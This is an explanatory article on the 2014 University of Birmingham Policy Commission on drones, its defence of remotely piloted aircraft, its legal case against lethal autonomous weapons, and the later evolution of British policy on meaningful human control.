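# The 2014 Birmingham Policy Commission on drones: autonomous weapons and international norms

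## The commission, its report and the line between drones and autonomous weapons

In October 2014 a University of Birmingham commission published *The Security Impact of Drones: Challenges and Opportunities for the UK*, a report on how Britain should acquire, use and regulate drones. Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the commission. It defended the Royal Air Force's armed drones, which pilots fly from the ground. It opposed weapons that would pick out and attack targets without a human making the decision, which critics call "killer robots". It also urged the government to help build international norms (shared standards of conduct for states) to restrain such weapons.

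In 2014 commentators could still treat killer robots as hypothetical. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which drones were steered by AI, beyond their operators' control, and one of them killed three civilians. According to AInauten's *Future AI weapons such as drones should have moral code*, a digest of a Guardian story, Omand has since changed his mind about autonomous weapons and now thinks software could make ethically better decisions than people under pressure.

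### Who sat on the commission and how it took evidence

Birmingham's policy commissions bring academics together with people from government, business and charities to inquire into one public question at a time. The drone inquiry was the sixth, following others on subjects such as nuclear energy and healthy ageing. The university announced it in September 2013 and launched it at fringe events at the Labour and Conservative party conferences. In the announcement, University of Birmingham's *Sir David Omand to head new commission* (2013), Omand asked whether a pilot "in an armchair on the ground" would make fewer targeting mistakes, or more because of detachment from the scene. This question was close to the centre of the later report. University of Birmingham's *Robot warfare*, an article from the time of the inquiry, gives one possible reason to expect fewer mistakes, which is that several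 people on the ground can check the evidence calmly.

Nicholas Wheeler, professor of international relations at Birmingham and director of its Institute for Conflict, Cooperation and Security, led the academic work. The University of Birmingham listed eleven other commissioners. Four of them (David Dunn, Peter Gray, Mark Webber and Stefan Wolff) worked at Birmingham, and Paul Schulte held an honorary chair at Wheeler's institute. Two others were retired senior officers. Sir Brian Burridge had commanded the RAF's Strike Command and was by then a vice president of Finmeccanica UK, a drone manufacturer. Lieutenant General Sir Paul Newton had served in the Iraq War and ran a strategy institute at Exeter. Keith Hayward was head of research at the Royal Aeronautical Society, and Sir David Veness was an honorary professor of terrorism studies at St Andrews. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, of the think tank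 Chatham House, was the international lawyer. Jennifer Gibson came from Reprieve, a legal charity and a fierce critic of American drone strikes.

The commission had more members who had commanded, supplied or studied air power than members who campaigned against its misuse. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that tracks British armed drones, remarked that Gibson seemed to be the only member representing civil society. This membership makes the commission's stand against autonomous weapons more striking, since few of its members had a professional reason to be wary of military technology.

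The commission invited written submissions from around the world and took evidence from British, American and French experts. Autonomy was on its agenda from the start. In its *Commission Global Consultation Exercise*, the University of Birmingham asked contributors how and when they expected fully autonomous systems to come into use, and in which countries' armed forces. It ended a list of legal questions by asking whether any of the answers would change if the system were fully autonomous. On regulation, it asked how anyone could verify limits on autonomy, and whether other states would act differently if Britain showed restraint, either alone, within NATO or the European Union, or as a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

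Part of the report was out of date by the time it came out. On 16 October 2014, after the commission had finished writing, the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, announced that some of the RAF's Reapers, its American-built armed drones, would go to Iraq to support the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The commission launched the report on 22 October at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in Whitehall. The press release, carried in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Making the case for drones* (2014), described the deployment as "entirely consistent" with the report's conclusions.

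### Why the pilot became the dividing line

This section quotes the report secondhand, from the university, the press and the report's critics. Its "central conclusion" was that drones "do not fundamentally alter" the moral and legal problems of air power so long as a pilot on the ground controls them, as quoted in the University of Surrey blog post *Feeling better about 'drones' shouldn't make us feel easy about war*. The commission likewise found "no convincing general ethical objection" to acquiring such aircraft, armed or unarmed, according to the Guardian story *UK should campaign for international ban on autonomous killer drones*, archived by News Sniffer. Whether a particular use was acceptable depended on the circumstances and the law of war, as with any other weapon.

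The argument for this starts from the rules under which the RAF flew. The Ministry of Defence had told Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur investigating armed drones, that its policy was to release no weapon from any aircraft unless there was "zero expectation of civilian casualties", and that its forces should presume anyone to be a civilian without clear evidence to the contrary. This policy was stricter than the law, which tolerates some civilian harm, and it covered both Reapers and manned jets. If the same air force applies the same rules and a trained officer still decides whether to fire, moving that officer from a cockpit to a control room does not change who is legally and morally responsible. The day after the launch, Omand and Wheeler wrote in the University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay, but the government must do more* that a drone differs from a manned aircraft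 by "the location, rather than the absence, of the pilot".

This is also why the commission cared so much about names. The report kept "drone" in its title, but the text used "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA), meaning an aircraft that a human on the ground flies and whose weapons that human releases. Wheeler told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's podcast *UK drones in the spotlight* that the members had had a "spirited discussion" about the term. He favoured RPA, partly because the Ministry of Defence used it and the report was meant to influence the ministry. He also worried that people who hear "drone" imagine there is no pilot, and then think of killer robots. Drone Wars UK had heard this complaint before and was not persuaded by it. But the commission was making an argument by choosing the term, because a remotely piloted aircraft has a pilot by definition.

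The case for the Reaper depends on its having a pilot, so it does not extend to a machine that decides for itself when to fire. Omand and Wheeler made the same point, saying that taking the pilot "out of the loop completely" would raise a different and more troubling problem. The commission called such machines lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, the name diplomats were starting to use, and described them as systems that "make their own targeting and weapon release decisions". States have no agreed legal definition, but the term usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

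The commission drew the line at the decision to attack, so it allowed a good deal of automation in other functions. It supported work to automate subsystems such as navigation. An aircraft that takes off, holds its course and lands by itself is still an RPA, as the commission uses the term, if a person chooses the target and releases the weapon.

The line between drones and autonomous weapons also had a political use. The commission named fear of killer robots as one of the obstacles to public acceptance of drones, and Omand and Wheeler expected an effective international agreement on LAWS to "mitigate controversies surrounding drone technology in general". Opposing autonomous weapons helped the case for remotely piloted ones. This helps to explain why a report so favourable to drones took such a firm position on a weapon that Britain said it had no plans to build, though it is no reason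 to think the opposition insincere or wrong.

### The law and the treaty behind the argument

The commission judged both drones and autonomous weapons by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three IHL duties come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking that a target is what it seems and calling off the attack if it is not.

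The Martens Clause exists because treaties cannot foresee every weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the Call* describes it as setting a baseline of protection for civilians and combatants, based on "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", where no specific treaty law exists. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can forbid by itself. The commission invoked it as well as the three duties in its case against LAWS, according to *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014), a summary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

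The commission wanted Britain to take the lead in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new rule. They held their first talks on LAWS in May 2014 and were due to resume them that November, a few weeks after the report's launch.

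### The objections to the finding on piloted drones

Drone Wars UK called the report "unashamedly 'pro-drone'" and first questioned the evidence for its judgement that British drone operations in Afghanistan had been "highly effective". At the launch, the group asked whether the commissioners had seen anything that was not already public. Wheeler answered that witnesses had given them non-public information orally, but it became clear that they had seen no unpublished figures on strikes. The group added that most of the report's facts about British strikes came from the group's own freedom of information requests.

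This is a serious objection, and the commission's response does not answer it. "Zero expectation of civilian casualties" describes what commanders must believe before they fire, not what happened afterwards. In March 2011 a British drone strike killed four Afghan civilians, and the commission itself asked the government to publish the inquiry into it. The evidence could support a finding that the RAF had strict rules, and perhaps that it took them seriously, but not how well they worked. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for still failing to record civilian harm, now in connection with its plans for AI.

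The other main dispute was whether drones make war easier to start. The worry was that a government would attack more readily if it could do so without risking its own pilots. The commission was "not persuaded", provided Parliament "plays its proper oversight function". Drone Wars UK replied that Parliament could hardly oversee what the ministry would not disclose, and guessed that only about 30 MPs knew the subject in any detail. It also thought the commission had answered too narrow a question, because armed drones were about to spread to many countries and careful scrutiny in Westminster would not restrain the others.

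The Surrey post criticised the commission's dismissal of the worry as equally weak, citing a passage in the report. The Reapers had not passed the airworthiness tests for British airspace, so they might have to stay abroad after Afghanistan, and Philip Hammond, then Defence Secretary, had spoken of bases "closer to areas of crisis". Keeping the fleet near crises would create a constant temptation to use it.

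In 2015, within a year of the commission's report, RAF drones killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of ISIS, in Syria, where Parliament had not approved military action. The NZ Herald reported it as Britain's first such attack on its own citizens when it was not at war. The prime minister, David Cameron, called it self-defence. A manned jet could have carried out the strike, so this one case cannot show that drones lowered the threshold for using force, but it does show how little the commission's condition about Parliament guaranteed. The strike also blurred a contrast the commission had relied on heavily, between British drones that flew only in recognised theatres of war and American drones that targeted individuals outside them.

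The Surrey post had questioned that contrast from the start. If Britain rejects the American legal case for killing suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, by implication it thinks its ally is breaking the law, but it will not say so. The commission pressed the government to be bolder on this point. According to Truthout's *UK Must "Do More" to Distance Itself from US Drone Programme*, it also recommended safeguards so that shared intelligence would not make Britain "inadvertently collude" in unlawful strikes. Wheeler said that the members had not wanted to conclude that Britain was already complicit, but Gibson, one of the members, said publicly that it was.

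The commission also wanted the ministry to practise "public diplomacy" on drones. Drone Wars UK took this to mean spin and asked for reliable data instead, but the commissioners strongly denied that they meant public relations. The government called the report "a useful contribution" in a parliamentary answer, Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, and repeated that existing law was sufficient for remotely piloted aircraft. The answer contained nothing about autonomous weapons.

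The critics did not dispute the commission's position on LAWS. Drone Wars UK reported the commission's opposition to these weapons without objection and said it would support some of the recommendations, though it did not say which. The Surrey post praised the commission for separating piloted drones from LAWS. The United Nations Association (UNA-UK), a charity that had given evidence, wrote in *Birmingham Policy Commission calls for international action on drones and killer robots* that it was pleased to find its own position reinforced.

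## Why the commission doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the law

The report's critics mostly shared its opposition to LAWS, so its reasons drew less argument than its finding on piloted drones. Those reasons combine a forecast of how soon engineers could build such weapons with a legal judgment that armed forces could not use them within IHL, whenever they arrived. The commission could be right about the law even if it was wrong about the timing, because a crude machine might be easy to build but impossible to use lawfully.

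### How strongly the commission put it

Accounts differ in how strongly they word the commission's doubt. CNAS understood the commission to believe that nobody could programme LAWS to comply with IHL "for the foreseeable future". In the passages of the report included in a Guardian story archived by News Sniffer, the commission went further and doubted that it would "ever be possible" to programme autonomous air systems to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Omand and Wheeler, in their University of Birmingham article, called the idea "a step well beyond presently conceivable technology" and later wrote, "This is not something that can be programmed." The press release in BATTLESPACE Updates stated outright that it "will not be possible" to develop autonomous weapons that meet the duty of distinction.

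"Ever" is a much stronger claim than "the foreseeable future". The commission could defend the weaker claim by knowing the state of the technology in 2014, but to defend "ever" it needed a reason that no future software could overcome. The publicity's flat "will not be possible" is stronger still, but the report itself expresses doubt. The fairest reading is that the members doubted a lawful machine would ever exist, without ruling it out.

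The commission did not think it impossible to build an autonomous weapon that broke the law. Straight after expressing doubts about programming the laws of war, it wrote, "We fear not all actors will be as prudent", and it would have no reason to fear imprudent governments if nobody could build the weapon. According to CNAS, the members also accepted that LAWS could carry out complicated tasks. They denied only that a machine could take over the complex decisions for which armed forces keep a human in charge.

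### The steps of the argument

CNAS lists the commission's legal arguments briefly. Most of them appear at length in *Losing Humanity* (2012), in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made an early case for a ban.

The first doubt concerned distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. In many recent wars fighters have worn no uniform, and soldiers have had to identify them by their conduct, which often means judging what they intend. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would probably recognise a game and a worried parent, but a robot might detect only two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. AI models can now describe a scene like that from a photograph, though doing so from a small drone, against an enemy who is trying to fool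 the sensors, is harder. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article in AISB Quarterly, raises a problem that better cameras would not solve. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and a programmer cannot turn that definition into a recognition algorithm.

On proportionality, the same article separates an easy problem from a hard one. Software may be good at the easy one, which is choosing the munition and aim that will do the least damage around a given target. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Human Rights Watch gave the example of an aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. The military value of killing the leader depends on the moment in the war, and a school bus may turn into the street. Military value and civilian harm have no common unit, and courts ask what a reasonable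 commander would have concluded.

The duty of precaution requires an attacker to call off an attack if the facts change, so somebody has to keep making these judgments until the weapon strikes. The commission also warned that LAWS "will face unanticipated situations and may act in an unintended fashion". Engineers can test a machine only against situations they have thought of, and an enemy has good reason to create others.

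Next comes accountability. If an autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime in a soldier, the commission thought it would be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible. Human Rights Watch went through the candidates:

- A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but he may have had no way to foresee what the machine would do.
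- A programmer would have to have intended the crime, and a bug is not an intention.
- Suing the manufacturer would fall to the victims, who are often poor and displaced and would have to go to a foreign court.
- Punishing the robot would be pointless.

The group conceded that a commander who deployed such a weapon recklessly could still be convicted. *Wishful Mnemonics* records a reply from Anderson and Waxman, two defenders of autonomous weapons, that trials after the event are only one of many ways to make armies obey the law. They are right, but only trials identify a culprit, so the other ways would be little comfort to victims if trials stopped working.

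A more recent legal analysis narrows the accountability gap. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that a human always makes the decision to launch, and that the attack begins when the human activates the weapon. The paper does not address accountability directly, but on this view a commander could not plead that the machine chose the target. Activating a weapon whose strikes he could not foresee would itself be the violation.

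The Martens Clause is the one part of the commission's case that better engineering would not address, because a machine that never misidentified anyone could still violate it. Human Rights Watch wrote in its summary that LAWS would "likely" contravene the clause, but later that they "might". Its evidence was a survey that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who favours such weapons, had helped to run. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in war, but Arkin cautioned against drawing statistical conclusions from the sample, and Human Rights Watch admitted that there was no consensus. Because the clause appeals to the public conscience, it is a weak basis for a prohibition while the public is divided.

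### The case for LAWS and the concession on air combat

The commission considered advocates' claims that LAWS could react faster, cause less collateral damage, and perhaps comply with the law better than humans do. Arkin had worked out the compliance claim in the most detail. He proposed an "ethical governor", a layer of software that must approve each attack. It first checks whether the attack would break any law or rule of engagement, and whether the machine's orders require it. It then estimates the likely military gain and civilian damage numerically, and allows the machine to fire only if the attack satisfies every constraint and keeps civilian damage to a minimum. Arkin argued that a robot without fear or an instinct for self-preservation could apply such rules more consistently than a soldier.

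He also gave the machine a variable for guilt. It rises each time a human reports an ethical violation, and past a set maximum the weapon locks:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

*Wishful Mnemonics* compares this to a thermostat and suggests that nobody would have been much impressed if Arkin had called it a "weapons disabler". The complaint about the name is fair, although a device that disables a weapon after repeated errors might still be worth having. The larger problem is that the governor depends on inputs about who is a combatant and how much a target is worth, and those are the judgments in dispute. Arkin himself thought it was too early to tell whether the scheme would work.

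The commission remained doubtful, above all about fighting on the ground. But according to CNAS, it accepted that LAWS offered unparalleled opportunities for gaining dominance in the air, and that this might tempt governments to pursue them and make a ban difficult. This is hard to reconcile with the report's doubt that "autonomous air systems" could ever exercise distinction, unless the commission was accepting the advantage in fights between aircraft, which are mostly military in a war zone, and doubting the ability of aircraft to distinguish between people and things on the ground.

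Civilians can be at risk even in the air. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Both sides of the argument can cite the case because, as Human Rights Watch recounts, the Pentagon's investigators thought that stress among the crew might have played a significant role but also asked for further study of the system's design.

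### A radar-hunting munition and a machine hunting fighters

The argument's strength depends on the weapon. Israel's Harpy, already in use during the commission's work, is a cross between a drone and a cruise missile. It flies itself to a patrol area and circles until it picks up a radar signal, which it compares with a database. Unless the database shows the radar as friendly, the Harpy attacks it without a human approving that particular target.

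Distinction is manageable here. The ICRC counts military radars, like tanks and warships, as military objectives "by nature", and a radar that is military when the weapon is launched will almost certainly still be military an hour later. The database may contain errors, but an officer can have it checked beforehand.

Proportionality is harder because, as *Wishful Mnemonics* points out, Harpy takes no account of whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school or hospital. The radar might be a military objective in either place, but the deaths underneath it could make the attack unlawful. Somebody therefore has to weigh the harm to civilians before launch and send the weapon only where there are no schools or hospitals to hit. The same person has to take precautions, and can survey the area, keep the patrol short and hold off if civilians are moving in. Under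 the ICRC's test, the user must make sure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. A careful officer could meet this test over a line of air defences in empty country, but probably not over a city.

A machine that circles over a town and attacks enemy fighters has no signature by which to identify them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals them for personal gain, but loses it while he is taking part in hostilities if he steals them to help the enemy, and the sensor data could be identical in both cases. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states, including the United States and Canada, take it as an offer to negotiate, while France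 and Belgium take it as surrender.

The officer who launches this machine cannot weigh proportionality, because nobody yet knows whom it will attack or who will be standing nearby. He also cannot take proper precautions, because there is no chosen target to check and a person can change from a lawful target to a protected casualty within seconds. With Harpy, a human can make most of the judgments in advance and leave the machine a matching task. In the town, nobody can make those judgments in advance, so they would go unmade unless the machine made them.

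The commission's case is therefore very strong against the machine in the town, but fairly weak against Harpy used away from civilians. The commission distinguished between air and ground, but that explains only part of the difference. The kind of target and the presence of civilians matter more.

### How near the weapons were

Whether autonomous weapons were near in 2014 depends on what the term covers. The usual definition, which the ICRC shares, is based only on whether a human intervenes after activation, so it includes mines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, one of these guns, in 1980. A policy memo from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which cites the Birmingham report, names the Phalanx and states, "Some LAWS [lethal autonomous weapons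 systems] are already in use."

The British government defined autonomy far more strictly. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay for the RAF's air power journal, Beldon (2015) cites the Ministry of Defence's definition, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent and direction". By that definition the Phalanx is only automated, because it follows precise instructions for situations its programmers defined. A Foreign Office minister could therefore write in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to "for many years, if at all".

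The commission defined autonomous weapons as systems that make their own targeting and weapon release decisions. That seems closer to a low standard of autonomy than a high one, and Harpy arguably meets it. But Omand and Wheeler clearly had a more capable machine in mind when they wrote of science fiction. Their forecast was reasonable for a machine that could tell civilians from fighters in the chaos of war, though machines that could identify radars using a database already existed when they published it.

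Human Rights Watch also set a fairly high bar for full autonomy and agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Its 2012 report cited a prediction by some military and robotics experts that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. It expected that armies would probably field cruder but still fully autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether human-like AI was possible. It pointed to precursors such as the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed along its border with the North for testing in 2010. The SGR-1 could detect a person two miles away by day and needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

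The campaigners and the commission agreed about the law but differed about the timing. The campaigners' view of the timing was more useful, because they warned governments to expect autonomous weapons before the artificial intelligence that might make them lawful. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had made a bolder estimate than either, that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025.

### An RAF officer's reply

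James Beldon was an RAF wing commander when he wrote his essay, and the views in it are his own. He accepted that humans were still the best judges of when to use lethal force, but disputed that they always would be. He argued that critics who said machines could not read human intentions were describing the technology of the day. They were also comparing machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes full of hatred. Humans have committed every crime against humanity so far. If a machine could one day apply IHL more reliably than people do, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle. Omand later changed his mind for similar reasons.

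This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could ever comply, but it does not address the weaker claim about the foreseeable future. Beldon more or less conceded this when the journal reprinted the essay in 2022, writing that AI had not advanced as quickly as he had expected.

The 2022 introduction also relies a good deal on Russian war crimes in Ukraine as proof of how badly humans behave. Beldon's argument is weaker here because it works best for an army that already wants to obey the law, and he himself describes those crimes as running through the whole Russian chain of command. Machines without fear or rage would not restrain a commander who wanted civilians dead, and they would never refuse an order. Human Rights Watch made this point in 2012, when it warned that such weapons would suit dictators who could not trust their troops to fire on their own people.

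### Autonomy on the battlefield since 2014

The most direct evidence that someone has built such a weapon and killed people with it comes from a Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) retells his account to New Scientist of an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ukrainian forces programmed ten quadcopters before launch and had no contact with them afterwards, not even video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

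UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. This evidence is weak because it comes from one man who works in the industry. But the technology he describes is fairly simple, since a drone that attacks whatever it sees does not need to discriminate between targets, which the commission thought impossible.

Other reports are harder to classify. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert writes that Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones in June 2026 to hit targets in Mariupol "without human intervention". He also writes that the drones were programmed to lock on to targets, but under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. It is also unclear whether the weapons used in the Russian attack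 on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were autonomous. Even so, Harpy and the Phalanx are enough to show that armed forces can build weapons that select and attack targets, and the Ukrainian reports suggest that armed forces are now using such weapons against people.

The Bakhmut attack is a good test of whether autonomous weapons can be used lawfully. If the planners knew that every civilian had left, their choice of place had already met the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. If they did not know what else might trigger the drones, the attack would be indiscriminate under the ICRC's analysis. Either way, drones that attacked everything they saw could not have spared a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC warns that using such weapons at scale could amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Ukraine's defence ministry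 prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It is much less worried about attacks on missiles, radars and warships. Militaries already use autonomous weapons against these targets, mostly where there are no civilians and under the supervision of someone who can intervene. The ICRC's view supports the commission's doubts about weapons that target people, but weakens any claim that no autonomous weapon can be lawful.

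The ICRC wants a new treaty and claims that only humans can reliably interpret a battlefield. The objection Beldon made in 2015, that this describes present technology, could be raised against that claim. The ICRC also makes two arguments that would be harder to meet with better software. One is that a commander who cannot predict or explain what a weapon will do is firing blind, however often the weapon turns out to be right, and that systems that keep learning after launch make this worse. The other is that IHL places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they cannot leave a machine to judge whether an attack is lawful. Beldon's reply would be that the law exists to protect people, so an army whose machines killed fewer civilians than its soldiers did would serve that purpose better. He gave no figures for that comparison because the machines he had in mind did not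 exist.

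## Human control as the test of an acceptable weapon

If the duties of IHL fall on people, a person has to control what a weapon does. The commission located that control in two decisions, choosing the target and releasing the weapon. This test works for a Reaper, whose crew makes both decisions while watching the target on a screen. It works less well when a person makes one broad decision and leaves the narrower ones to a machine. An officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley has in some sense chosen the targets without seeing them.

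### The letter of 5 November 2014

Campaigners and diplomats call the fuller test "meaningful human control". The passages of the report that the university and the press quoted do not include the phrase, but Omand endorsed it two weeks after the launch, in *Open letter to Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond* (2014). His fellow signatories were Tom Watson and Martin Caton, MPs who chaired parliamentary groups on drones and on the protection of civilians, and Admiral Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy. The four made a request about the Geneva talks and also asked Britain and other states for three things.

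The signatories wanted each state to publish a comprehensive policy on autonomous weapons, including a requirement that "individual attacks" remain under meaningful human control. They also wanted earlier legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break the law, and they asked for this check before a state developed any system with significantly more automation. Their example was software that generates "attack profiles", which suggests that they wanted a review even where a human would still release the weapon. This was stricter than anything the commission had said about automating subsystems.

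Finally, they asked states to explain how they ensured meaningful human control over weapons in development, on trial or already in use. Outsiders had little way of finding this out. The British government did not publish its weapon reviews and, when asked, did not commit to reporting to Parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

### What Article 36 added to "a human in the loop"

The letter did not define meaningful human control. The phrase came from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the rule on weapon reviews and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The group set out the idea in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy. The paper built on a promise that Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, had made in the Lords a few weeks earlier, that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise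 but thought it ruled out very little, because even a fully autonomous weapon would be under human control in the weak sense that a human somewhere had set the limits of its mission.

"A human in the loop" has the same defect. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), an article from a Catalan peace institute, pointed out that either expression could mean something as simple as pressing a button. Article 36 wanted the people in charge of an attack to have adequate information about the area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. It also wanted an operator to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the result.

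The control also has to cover each individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but it thought control stopped being meaningful once a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects.

An American strike that hit a school in the Iran war of 2026 shows why the requirement for information matters. According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, an algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly using out-of-date data, and human oversight failed to catch the error. If the reports are right, the strike would have satisfied a rule that required only a person's approval.

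Article 36's test has gaps too. The group did not say how much information is adequate, and it said its list might be incomplete. It is also unclear where one attack ends and the next begins. So the government had some reason to tell Parliament in November 2014 that meaningful human control was "an emergent concept" which it was still working to define. But a vague standard can still decide clear cases, and armies are expected to apply proportionality, which is also vague.

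### What Britain had promised by 2014

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems, the Ministry of Defence said it "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command and control. In the same note, which Article 36 quotes at length, the ministry was much less cautious about whether such systems would be lawful. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that "this would be entirely legal" provided the system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement.

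The ministry expected that a machine would need some form of artificial intelligence to apply distinction and proportionality, and thought this would probably arrive in less than 15 years. It thought some autonomous operation was probably achievable already where targets were easy to tell apart and little else was around. The commission agreed that a machine would have to satisfy IHL but disagreed with the ministry about whether one ever could. Article 36 objected to the whole approach, arguing that the ministry was treating legal judgment as a software problem, when the law gets its force from people who are free to break it and choose to comply.

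Ministers sounded firmer than the doctrine. Besides Astor's promise, the government said in March 2013 that no planned "offensive" system would be able to attack targets without a human involved in the decision. The Commons Defence Committee repeated both commitments as current policy in its 2014 report on drones. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary report echoes calls for greater transparency in drone operations* welcomed the statement and asked what "human control" meant.

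The government gave a partial answer that November, when it told Parliament that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. It said humans also found all the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx, and that even with those a human had to authorise the release.

This left open what a machine could do after the release. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015), a briefing for parliamentarians, asked the British delegation whether the weapon could pick out one vehicle from a group that a human had chosen, decide for itself what to strike, or do more than that.

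In a statement published in Article 36's *UK and other states must set out clear policy to prevent development*, Omand reasoned that because the policy required every weapon to be under human control, Britain would not develop LAWS and so had "rightly forsworn" them. West welcomed the policy in the same statement but saw "a need to define what exactly that means". West was right to be more careful, because Omand's inference holds only if the government's idea of LAWS covered every weapon that lacks real human control, and it did not.

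### A weapon that escapes the British definition

The ministry's definition, as Beldon cited it, reserved "autonomous" for a system that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. In its 2016 paper *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36 called this a "narrow and futuristic" concept that left out the weapons engineers were actually developing.

Suppose an army buys a drone that carries four small missiles. An officer chooses a 30-kilometre stretch of road behind enemy lines, loads the drone with the shapes and heat patterns of enemy armoured vehicles, and launches it. For six hours the drone flies up and down the road and fires at anything that matches, while nobody watches the video.

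Under the British definition this drone is merely automated. It cannot understand why the commander wants the vehicles destroyed, or recognise that destroying them has become pointless because the enemy has abandoned them. It follows instructions that people wrote in advance. The government could buy it and still say truthfully, by its own definition, that it did not intend to develop autonomous weapons. It might even say that a human had authorised the release of weapons when the drone was launched.

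The drone fails Article 36's test. The officer took a positive action, and investigators could identify him, but he did not know why the drone picked any particular vehicle or who was nearby. If it fires in the first hour and again in the fifth, 20 kilometres away, those are separate attacks, and he has not thought about either of them.

A modest change in how the army uses the drone would probably be enough for it to pass Article 36's test. The officer could see a column of tanks on live video, check the road around it and order the attack a minute later. The machine would still select which tank each missile hits, but only from a column that the officer had seen and judged. The test allows a machine to make some choices, but it limits how far a strike can depart, in time and distance, from what a human knew when ordering it.

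Article 36 was also worried about Taranis, a stealthy unmanned prototype that BAE Systems and the ministry were developing. They were testing its ability to locate and engage targets autonomously. These tests do not prove that the ministry meant to let such an aircraft fire without permission. Still, the definition would have allowed it to, as long as the aircraft could not understand its commander's purpose. A promise not to develop a machine that nobody can yet build hardly constrains a government. By 2018 critics were accusing the ministry of "sleight of hand" for defining autonomous weapons differently from other governments. *Off the Leash*, a Drone Wars UK report, repeated the accusation.

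### From "human control" to "context-appropriate human involvement"

In November 2020 the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. UNA-UK's *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) asked whether the policy on human intervention had changed. In June 2022 the ministry published new wording in its policy on military AI, requiring "context appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks targets.

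This was a considerable change. The old policy defined autonomy so narrowly that the question of how to supervise an autonomous weapon hardly came up. The new wording describes weapons by what they do, much as the ICRC does, and accepts that Britain may use autonomous ones under certain conditions. In an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, the government said that it had no "fully" autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Because that statement covered only "fully" autonomous weapons, the government could consistently add that "when deploying autonomous weapon systems" it would keep human involvement "meaningful and context-appropriate" throughout a weapon's lifecycle, from the first design work to its use in the field.

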